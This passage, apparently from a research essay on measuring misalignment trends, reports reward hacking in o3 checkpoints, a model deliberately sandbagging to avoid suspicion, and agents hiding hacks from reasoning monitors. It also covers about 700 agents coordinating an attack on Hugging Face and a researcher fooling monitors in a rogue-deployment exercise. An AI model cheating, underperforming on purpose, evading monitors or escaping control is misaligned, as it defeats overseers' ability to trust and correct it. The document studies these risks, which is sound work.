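They then tested four checkpoints (versions saved at different stages) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed at capability and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three coding-style choices, every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law), and both directions of each preference. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other three authorities.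 Preferences between those three changed comparatively little, so the later models had not become more responsive to authority in general.

Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment on honesty, using an early and a late checkpoint. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it then needed to complete its task. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

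| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 68 |

The last column shows the odds of breaking the promise in one condition divided by the odds in the other. For the coding tests, the paper reports the logarithm of this ratio, because a percentage-point gap cannot grow much once a rate is near 0% or 100%.

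A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same contrast between the checkpoints. The trend was strong on short programming problems and on the promise test, but weaker or uncertain on two other coding tests. The invented documents also made honesty more prominent in general. Both conditions made the early checkpoint break promises much less often than before, so the gap between conditions is more informative than the rate in either one.

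This is some of the best evidence of a trend in a misaligned tendency, because the model, the tests and the developer stayed the same while only the amount of training changed. Comparisons between released models rarely hold so much constant. But four checkpoints from one run are too few to establish a growth rate, and the honesty result is based on only two.

The finding may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues' own results also varied between models. Training gpt-oss-120b to reward-hack raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points, while the same comparison for Kimi K2.5, another open model, showed a smaller rise,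 from 2 to 15.

### Why a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., December 2026) proposes a general method for studying such changes, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The method quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments about reward-seeking or scheming that have so far been mostly verbal.

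*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper from the previous month, shows how one can do this kind of accounting. It uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + E(w × Δs)

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, and *w* is the response's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The first term, *selection*, is positive when training favours responses that show the trait. The second, *transmission*, covers changes in *s* for the same response. It is zero if *s* depends only on the text and the judge stays the same, but it can matter for traits that researchers measure from a model's internal activity.

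For example, suppose 20% of a model's responses mention the grader, and a round of training makes those responses 1.5 times as likely. The share rises to 30%, and the selection term is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10. This can happen even if the grader never rewards the mentions themselves, as long as responses that include them tend to score well for other reasons. Biologists call the equivalent process hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits next to a useful one.

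*Trait Hitchhiking* applies this to hints. If prompts often include a correct hint about the answer, responses that follow the hint earn more reward, so the model may learn to follow wrong hints too. The paper tracks how much wrong hints influence the model across training runs that differ in how often the hints are right.

*Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to ask when reward-seeking should beat narrower habits. It hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and van der Weij and colleagues' framework leads to a similar prediction when compute is fixed. Suppose 10,000 training episodes are split evenly across 10 environments. A model can then practise a trick that works in only one environment for 1,000 episodes. With 1,000 environments, it can practise that trick for only 10. In both cases, a habit of working out what the grader rewards can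 earn reward in all 10,000 episodes.

In the toy model, reward-seeking can dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided that training is varied enough. On a plot of its initial rate against the variety of training, with both axes logarithmic, the boundary of the region where it dominates is close to a straight line. If each tenfold drop in the initial rate required ten times as much variety, reward-seeking that began in one response per million would need 1,000 times as much variety to dominate as reward-seeking that began in one per thousand.

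The variety of a model's training could be a useful horizontal axis for a misalignment trend, since developers know it before they finish training. But the straight line comes from a toy model, and nobody has yet shown that real models released over several years follow it.

### What successive releases show

Some information about released models comes from *system cards*, the safety documents that developers publish with them. Besides METR's findings on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, Højmark and colleagues list several results from these documents and from their own tests:

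- In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor that read Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one.
- Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".
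- Two of the o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of transcripts.

These findings show that the problem occurs at more than one company, but they do not show a trend. The 5% is a share of training episodes and is based on the model's internal activity, while the 39–42% is a share of runs on tests designed to bring out reward-seeking and is based on the models' behaviour. Plotting the two in order of release would show a large fall that reflects only the change of measure.

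Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, asked models of different generations the same questions. The study tested 18 models from six developers between February and June 2026. Each question was a short passage with a blank, and the model chose one of five ways to fill it, which the study scored from 1 to 5. On 14 of the 18 scales, a high score meant a clear fault, such as deferring to authority, giving weak arguments equal weight or being overconfident.

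| Developer | Older model → newer model | Traits on which the newer model scored lower |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 → GPT-5 | 7 of 8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 8 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet → Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 8 |
| xAI | Grok 3 mini → Grok 4 Fast | 4 of 6 |

In total, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. If each comparison were an independent coin toss, a result this lopsided would happen about 3 times in 100,000. But the traits overlap, since several are forms of sycophancy, and a single change in training could lower all of them. If each of the four transitions counts as one coin toss instead, the chance of improvement in all four is about 1 in 16.

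The count also gives every fall the same weight. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5, the score for sycophancy towards authority fell from 1.73 to 1.51, while the score for sycophancy about facts fell only from 1.36 to 1.32. Bosnjakovic tested each model once per trait, so it is unclear whether a difference of 0.04 would appear again in a second run. Bosnjakovic also has not established that the scores predict behaviour outside the questionnaire.

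Still, the direction is interesting because older work found the opposite. In *Safetywashing*, more capable models were more sycophantic. Bosnjakovic suggests that developers now put more effort into the later stages of training that shape behaviour, but does not test this explanation. One comparison in the study fits it. Claude Opus 4.6 is much more capable than Haiku 4.5, yet it scored lower on only 4 of 8 traits. If capability itself reduced these faults, Opus should have scored lower on more of them.

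GPT-5.2 also scored lower than GPT-5 on only 4 of 8 traits, and Grok 4.1 Fast scored lower than Grok 4 Fast on 4 of 6. The faults therefore declined between major versions but did not change consistently between smaller updates.

### Why the rates change direction

If developers find faults in one generation and train against them in the next, rates of misaligned behaviour would likely fall in steps. Progress then depends on which faults developers noticed and how hard they worked on each. Capability rises more steadily because every developer works to increase it.

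Training against one fault can also change others. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which a research group trained a model to show more or less of each of 24 propensities, then measured the effect on all of them. The group invited people to forecast the results before publishing them. A score of 0 meant a forecast gave no useful information, and the highest possible score was about 0.85. The best forecasts scored between 0.30 and 0.36, depending on how the organisers treated blank entries. Forecasters could therefore do better than chance, but not well enough for a developer to rely on a fix having no side effects.

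A trend line that followed whichever developer had the most capable model would also jump each time a different developer took the lead, even if no developer's own models had changed. In Bosnjakovic's study, the average score for sycophancy towards authority was 1.59 for Anthropic's models and 1.94 for Meta's and Mistral's. That gap of 0.35 is larger than the improvement of 0.22 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Haiku 4.5. Across the 14 faults, Anthropic had the lowest or second-lowest average on 13 and Meta had the highest on 10, although one small Meta model accounts for much of its result.

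Tests also change between releases, often for good reasons, such as when models no longer misbehave on the old test or its scenarios have leaked into the training data. Suppose three generations misbehave in 20%, 10% and 5% of runs on an old test. The developer then writes a harder test, and the fourth generation misbehaves in 15% of runs. The published rate has tripled, but the harder test may explain the increase.

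Running the third generation on the new test, as METR did with older models for Time Horizon 1.1, would make the two generations comparable. If the third generation misbehaves in 25% of those runs, the fourth generation's rate is two fifths lower, which corresponds to about 3% on the old test. Statisticians link consumer price indices in a similar way when the basket of goods changes. The calculation assumes that an improvement lowers the rate by the same proportion on both tests, which is worth checking on more than one model.

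Even with identical tests, the rate at release depends on both capability training, which may encourage reward-seeking, as it appeared to in o3, and safety training, which reduces it. The following invented series shows what can happen when the effect of capability training is regular and the effect of safety training is not.

| Generation | Misbehaviour before safety training | Share removed by safety training | Misbehaviour at release |
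|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 95% | 1% |
| 3 | 40% | 85% | 6% |

The rate of misbehaviour before safety training doubles every generation, but the rate at release halves between the first two releases and then rises sixfold. Someone who saw only those two releases would forecast a further fall.

In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research gave a related reason for changing its priorities. It ranks tests of current models second because they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". Its first priority is now to study how trends such as longer reinforcement-learning tasks and growing situational awareness shape behaviour.

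To build a trend line, researchers could similarly measure models before and after safety training and plot the two rates separately. The rate before safety training may be regular enough to extrapolate, and the difference between the two would show whether safety training is keeping up. Outside researchers can do this only when a developer shares the intermediate checkpoints, as OpenAI did for o3.

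## How a measured rate can fall while the behaviour does not

Researchers could run identical tests on every generation of models, before and after safety training, and still record a fall in misbehaviour that does not happen in real use. One cause is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the tests it mistakes for real work and in 2% of the tests it recognises. If it recognises 20% of all tests, the measured rate is 8.4%. If its successor misbehaves at the same two rates but recognises 80% of all tests, the measured rate is 3.6%. The measured rate more than halves, although both models misbehave 10% of the time in real work.

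METR's time horizon mostly avoids this problem, because a model that recognises a capability test usually still tries to pass it. A model could still underperform on purpose, and METR has improved the monitors it uses to catch this. It has also started to study how well models can work out how to tamper with an evaluation.

### Does recognition grow with size?

Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that models' recognition of being tested increases predictably with model size. They tested 15 open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, using a *probe*, a method for detecting a particular signal in a model's internal activity. They recorded each model's activity on about 200 contrasting examples of testing and ordinary use, and took the average difference between the two. They then checked how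 well this difference sorted 400 other prompts into tests and real requests.

Chaudhary and colleagues score the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt and a randomly chosen real one in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The distance from 0.5 grew with model size along what they describe as a power law, which would let testers forecast awareness in future models. However, that distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the growth has to level off. They also left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, saying that Qwen might have seen test material in training.

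In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) added Qwen back and tested more model sizes within each family. Manek also asked the models directly whether each prompt came from a test. The table shows seven of the 11 models.

| Model | Parameters | Probe score (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 56% |
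| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 0.59 | 51% |

Qwen's probe scores rise, fall and partly recover, while Gemma's fall steadily. Which Qwen models appear most aware also depends on which of the two measures is used. Two checks found no sign that memorised test questions explain the pattern.

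The power law therefore seems to result from which models Chaudhary and colleagues included. Neither study settles what happens in the largest commercial models, which are far bigger than those studied and have had much more reinforcement learning. A probe also shows only that a model's activity contains information that separates the two kinds of prompt, and that information could be as superficial as the prompts' format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such information in all six open models it tested, with scores above 0.7, but that does not mean the models act on it.

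Better evidence of growth comes from a single training run. OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training. The share of alignment test runs in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on alignment tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

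OpenAI had found earlier that these remarks affected how often o3 misbehaved. Yet in many of the test scenarios, misbehaviour stayed high or increased as the remarks became more common. A model can recognise a test but misjudge which behaviour the test rewards, so awareness does not always lower the measured rate.

The changes between that stage and o3's release are harder to interpret. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify logs, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or still reasoned about graders without writing it down. In another scenario, where a high test score would stop the model's release, misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% and such reasoning from 23.5% to 54.5%.

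Evaluators could publish the share of runs in which the model mentions a test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with its behaviour in the rest. This is only a partial remedy, because the scenarios that look most like tests may also be the most tempting, and a model can recognise a test without saying so. Earlier work cited by Chaudhary and colleagues found that researchers can also strengthen or suppress test awareness by changing the model's internal signal of it. Evaluators could run every test with and without suppression and track the gap between the two rates. They would have to locate the signal afresh in each model, since Manek found it strongest in the last layers of some small models and in the first layers of the largest Qwen models.

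### Penalising the evidence

A model's written reasoning is a good indicator of misbehaviour only if training does not reward or penalise that reasoning. If training penalises reasoning that mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by leaving the shortcut out of its reasoning while still taking it.

Google analysed a small existing training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

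| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the number of hacks rose by 26%, the same as the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left out would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. Someone counting only the hacks that the model mentioned would have seen a 10% fall, and someone counting hacking-related terms would have seen a 61% fall, even though hacking had increased.

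In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. But this compares only two runs, and the 26% refers to features that tend to accompany hacking, which may not rise in exact proportion to the hacks.

Other companies have let graders see written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of their training episodes. OpenAI's graders had also seen the reasoning of several recent models. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' overall monitorability score stayed fairly constant.

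Redwood says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would otherwise have caused. The mistake could still have had a small effect on rare statements. An affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose the model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of those episodes, and the grader marked it down each time. That would be 15 in every million training episodes, too few to show up in an overall score, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning such aims. Redwood puts the chance that the training suppressed this sort of statement at perhaps 3%.

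A trend in misalignment would depend heavily on those rare statements. Another Redwood post, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, warns that the effect could also carry over to later models, because companies may use one model's reasoning to start training the next.

OpenAI discovered its mistake with a new automated system that detects when graders can see a model's reasoning. Such systems can prevent most of these accidents, but training on a model's final answers alone can also change its reasoning. Researchers therefore also need a measure that nobody uses in training and that does not rely on what the model writes about its conduct. In Google's run, the features of the finished solutions provided such a measure. A fall in admitted hacks would be more reassuring if those features became rarer too.

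### Behaviour too rare to appear in a test

If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of finding nothing. Ten million uses would still produce about 1,000 cases.

If *n* independent runs show no cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. At a true rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand clean runs are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3%, or 30,000 cases in ten million uses.

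Measuring a trend takes much more data than setting a single bound. A tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 behaviour. To have an 80% chance of showing that the rate has halved in the next model, the tester needs roughly 470,000 runs of each model. METR avoids this problem by including tasks that a model passes about half the time.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn from tests in which the unwanted behaviour never appears. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so every prompt has an *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the behaviour on a given attempt. One prompt might produce it once in a million attempts and another once in a thousand. A tester who tries each prompt once would probably see no misbehaviour from either, even though the second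 is a thousand times as likely to produce it.

Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts tends to grow in a regular way as *n* increases:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

Here *Q*(*n*) is the level that one prompt in *n* exceeds, and *C* and *k* are constants that they estimate from the test. They convert the ten highest probabilities to a scale on which this relation is a straight line, fit the line and extend it. They ignore the other prompts because typical prompts provide little information about extreme ones.

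In this invented example, the first two rows are measurements and the last two are forecasts.

| Prompts | Highest elicitation probability | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third. Researchers could therefore use a 1,000-prompt test in which the model never misbehaved to predict that at least one of 100,000 prompts would probably elicit misbehaviour about once in 60 attempts.

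Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances and on misaligned choices. For the misaligned choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The model then answered multiple-choice questions under these instructions. In each question, one option had the model seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. The baseline in the table assumes that the converted probabilities of all prompts follow a bell curve.

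| What they forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of giving a specific dangerous instruction | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Share of standing instructions that make a misaligned choice more likely than not | Factor of 11 | Factor of 12,600 |

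In the first row, 72% of the tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a few very bad forecasts inflate the average. The second row overstates how well the method works where people would most need it. When no instructions in the test had made a misaligned choice more likely than not, the method's average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the baseline.

The method's forecasts were off by a factor of 11 on average, so it could distinguish a rate of 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 10 million, but could not detect a halving of the rate between two models. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas companies handle billions of requests. They also relied on the assumption that prompts in real use resemble those in the test. Evaluation awareness would undermine this assumption. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, its elicitation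 probabilities there would be low, which would make the forecast too low.

The method is also easiest to apply to short answers. Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a fixed sentence or a multiple-choice option directly from the model, but to estimate how often an agent sabotages a long task, a tester would have to run the whole task many times for each prompt.

### Detectors that change, and detectors that do not

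A company that looks for misbehaviour in real use has plenty of data, but the number of cases it finds depends on its detector. Suppose a million runs include 100 violations. An old detector catches half of them and also flags 1 in 10,000 runs without a violation, so it reports 50 real cases and 100 false ones. A new detector catches 80% of violations but flags 5 in 10,000 runs without one, so it reports 80 real cases and 500 false ones. The count has almost quadrupled, from 150 to 580, although the model has not changed. If the new detector had the old false-positive rate, the count would have risen only to 180.

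False positives matter more when the behaviour is rarer. METR's monitoring experiments used a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of innocent runs, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms in a million such runs. People can check the flagged cases, as OpenAI did when it looked for reasoning about graders and oversight in real use. It confirmed such reasoning in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT replies. Checking removes false alarms but doesn't find cases the detector missed.

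Keeping an old detector does not solve the problem, because models change too. During o3's training, words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" increasingly came to mean whoever was overseeing or grading the model. OpenAI's researchers noticed this only after extensive reading. A detector that searched for fixed words, such as "grader" and "test", would have missed more and more of this reasoning.

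One remedy, proposed in an attempt to forecast loss of control mathematically, is to keep old models and re-audit them as methods improve. Each year, auditors test the same model with the best methods available, on tasks typical of its real use. The total misbehaviour found should approach all that anyone will ever detect in that model. In this invented example, each row follows one model through successive audits.

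| Model released in | Rate found in 2024 | Rate found in 2025 | Rate found in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.8% |
| 2025 | | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 2026 | | | 1.3% |

A graph of the rate measured at each model's release would rise from 1.0% to 1.2% to 1.3%. The 2026 audits, which use the same methods on all three models, show a fall from 1.8% to 1.3%. Insurers use similar tables to estimate how many claims from recent years they have yet to receive.

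According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro controls the content of its written reasoning better than any current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the test did not exist yet. Anyone who tested only newer models would have missed the highest point on the graph.

The comparison is fair only if the false-positive rate stays the same from audit to audit, or if auditors measure it and correct for it. They can set each new detector's threshold using runs that people have confirmed as innocent. They need many such runs, because the 3/*n* rule applies here too. To be 95% confident that a detector wrongly flags no more than 1 in 10,000 innocent runs, auditors need to test it on about 30,000 innocent runs with no false alarms.

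Auditors who consistently detect a random tenth of all misbehaviour can still track its growth accurately. But if misbehaviour that is unusually hard to detect became more common, the audited rate could fall while the true rate rose. An example is a model that behaves well almost always and waits for a rare, valuable opportunity. Re-audits might give some warning, because auditors would keep finding substantial numbers of new cases in old models for longer than they used to. However, if no later method could detect this behaviour, the totals would level off as usual, at a figure that was too low.

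## From test scores to real incidents and forecasts of lost control

Studying incidents in real use largely avoids the problem of models behaving better when they recognise a test. But researchers don't know how often people used the models without trouble, or how many incidents went unreported.

### Counting incidents from public posts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes how the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, looks for incidents on X, where users post screenshots of AI agents behaving badly. CLTR searches for posts that mention AI, contain a word related to scheming or an expression of shock, and include an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discards the clearly irrelevant posts. Claude Opus 4.6 then scores each remaining post from 0 to 9 for evidence of scheming, which the paper defines as the covert pursuit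 of misaligned goals.

Posts that score 5 or more count as credible, including those that show only misalignment or only concealment. The researchers then merge posts about the same event and remove experiments. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, 3.39 million posts yielded 183,420 possible reports, 895 credible ones and 698 separate incidents. No incident scored 9. In the only one that scored 8, an agent published a blog post shaming a volunteer who had rejected its code.

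The count rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a factor of 4.9. Over the same period, possible reports rose by a factor of 1.7 and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by a factor of 1.3, so more talk about AI doesn't explain the whole increase. The same model scored every report, which rules out a change of detector as the explanation.

However, neither comparison measures how much people use AI agents. The number of incidents that CLTR finds depends on several things:

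incidents found = agent sessions × incidents per session × share that users notice and post

If agent sessions tripled and users became 1.6 times as likely to post about an incident, the count of reported incidents would rise by a factor of 4.8 even if the agents behaved the same way. The share of incidents that users notice can also fall. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* warned that people check agents' work less carefully as the agents prove useful, so the count could fall while control weakens.

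CLTR has continued the count as its Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK AI Security Institute. It recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If incidents had kept doubling about every 52 days, as in the original paper, July would have had about 2,000.

The later figures may not be comparable with the earlier ones. InternetUA's *Кількість випадків неконтрольованої поведінки штучного інтелекту подвоїлась за місяць* (2026) reports that CLTR described the latest two months as the highest on record. If those months were June and July, this contradicts the paper, which found 319 incidents in February and March. In that case, either CLTR changed its counting rules or one of the reports is wrong. The Observatory warns that its numbers depend on how widely people use AI tools and how willing they are to post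 about problems.

Counts based on news stories have grown more slowly. *AI Incident Roundup* reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, added 101 entries between August and October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026). These are the dates when editors added the entries, sometimes long after the incidents happened. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also collects incidents from the news. It says incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

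| Series | Earlier count | Later count | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaffer Shane and colleagues, posts on X | 65 in October–November 2025 | 319 in February–March 2026 | 4.9 times in four months |
| Loss of Control Observatory, posts on X | 158 in June 2026 | 306 in July 2026 | 1.9 times in one month |
| AI Incident Database, mostly news | 101 in August–October 2025 | 148 in May–July 2026 | 1.5 times in nine months |

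These series have no common growth rate, and none of them includes the number of agent sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* avoids the second problem by examining a set of real coding sessions. It found severe cases of evading a monitor in around 2% of sessions and of misrepresenting success in about 2%, though some sessions may have had both. Repeating the study on similar sessions every few months would give a better trend than any of the counts above, but companies or users would have to share their private sessions.

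### One break-in or 700

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim was to learn how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat.

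Someone counting incidents could record this as one event or 700. CLTR's rule for merging reports would make it one, but CLTR might not count it at all, because it excludes experiments and the agents were taking a test when they attacked a real company.

The share of agents that misbehaved is just as unclear.

| Agents included | Share that joined the attack |
|---|---|
| All the agents OpenAI launched, taken as at least 20,000 | 3.5% or less |
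| The 1,200 or so that used the message board | About 58% |
| The 533 that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack | Over 90% |

These percentages aren't propensities in the usual sense, because the agents influenced one another. Agents that joined the board during the attack took part very quickly, and some pressed others to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. By the standard formula for clustered data, 700 agents whose decisions have a correlation of 0.1 provide about as much information as 10 independent agents.

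The dates are also partly arbitrary. OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated, which ended on July 13. OpenAI says agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and compromised more of the company's own systems after July 13. With a longer window, the attack might be one episode in an event lasting months. The most useful record would list one event and give the number of agents, the duration and the damage separately.

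People have rated its severity very differently. On August 6, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) placed this and two other recent incidents at level 2 on its scale from 0 to 5 in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). METR's findings, published 20 days later, include attempts at concealment and extensive cooperation between agents, which could justify a higher level.

Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave a personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier. Cotra was considering the incident's scale, the agents' cooperation and deceptiveness, and how ambitious and long-term their aims were. These are sensible things to compare, but the percentage has no defined unit, so another expert could accept the same facts and say 5%.

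METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the collection of 44 cases mentioned earlier, has a more usable scale. It grades overreach and deception separately, each in four tiers, by how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. The tiers range from agents that stay within the task's bounds to agents that resist an active investigation or a shutdown attempt. A serious attempt that does no damage can therefore still get a high grade.

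Within each tier, a language model grades deception by how hard it would have been to discover reliably. One could measure that difficulty in hours of investigation, as METR measures tasks in hours of human work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI on the July incident and used about $400,000 worth of AI analysis. But they already knew an attack had happened, and much of the work came from the attack's size rather than how well the agents hid it.

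The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised. METR found only small, obvious cases of disguised actions, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The 44 cases cannot show a trend either. METR took 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards, 18 from its own evaluations, three from an OpenAI blog post and two from companies that shared them anonymously. A company that publishes more about its models' faults will therefore appear more often. METR also kept only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it had found.

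### METR's assessment of four companies

A company assessment can use unpublished evidence. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to confidential information such as how the companies used them. The report covers February and March.

The assessment focuses on one threat, a *rogue deployment*, in which a group of AI agents runs autonomously without people's knowledge or permission. This is narrower than loss of control in general, and specific enough to investigate. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* presents the assessment in terms of means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal case.

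To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information about the agents' work inside the companies. Agents could complete software projects that would take an expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to appear to have finished. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites METR's finding that 16% of successful runs on the hardest evaluation tasks involved cheating. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

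To test opportunity, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Models at the time had to write out long reasoning, so METR concluded that the same attack would be very hard for a model.

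METR reached three conclusions:

- Agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR expressed these conclusions in words, without a probability. There is no record of past rogue deployments from which to calculate one, and nobody has a tested rule for combining evidence as different as a benchmark score, a three-week exercise by one person and a fact about a model's architecture. Multiplying separate estimates of means, motive and opportunity would be misleading, because a more capable agent might both find more opportunities and hide its motives better.

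A verbal judgement is harder to plot than a number, but METR could still produce a trend by asking the same questions every year and recording which kinds of rogue deployment had become plausible. It says it could repeat such assessments periodically.

### Using a time horizon to argue that a model is safe

METR's second conclusion is partly an argument from inability, in which a model is safe because it could not succeed even if it tried. Time horizons seem well suited to such arguments. If a skilled person would need 40 hours to set up a rogue deployment, and an agent has a time horizon of 10 hours, the agent looks well short of being able to set one up.

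But an agent can sometimes complete tasks longer than its 50% time horizon. With the steepness of 0.7 used in earlier examples, this agent would have about a 20% chance of success. If ten agents tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 89%. That is probably too high, because real attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, and a failed one might alert the company.

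A company could instead set a limit at the task length where the agent's chance of success is only 1%. On METR's logistic curve, the chance falls to 1% for tasks that take a person about 950 hours. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, as in Ord's half-life model, it would fall to 1% at 66 hours. METR has too few long tasks to confirm the logistic curve at 950 hours, in the part of the curve that matters most for safety.

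Agents were weaker at stealth than at programming, so a time horizon measured on software tasks probably overstates how well they could hide.

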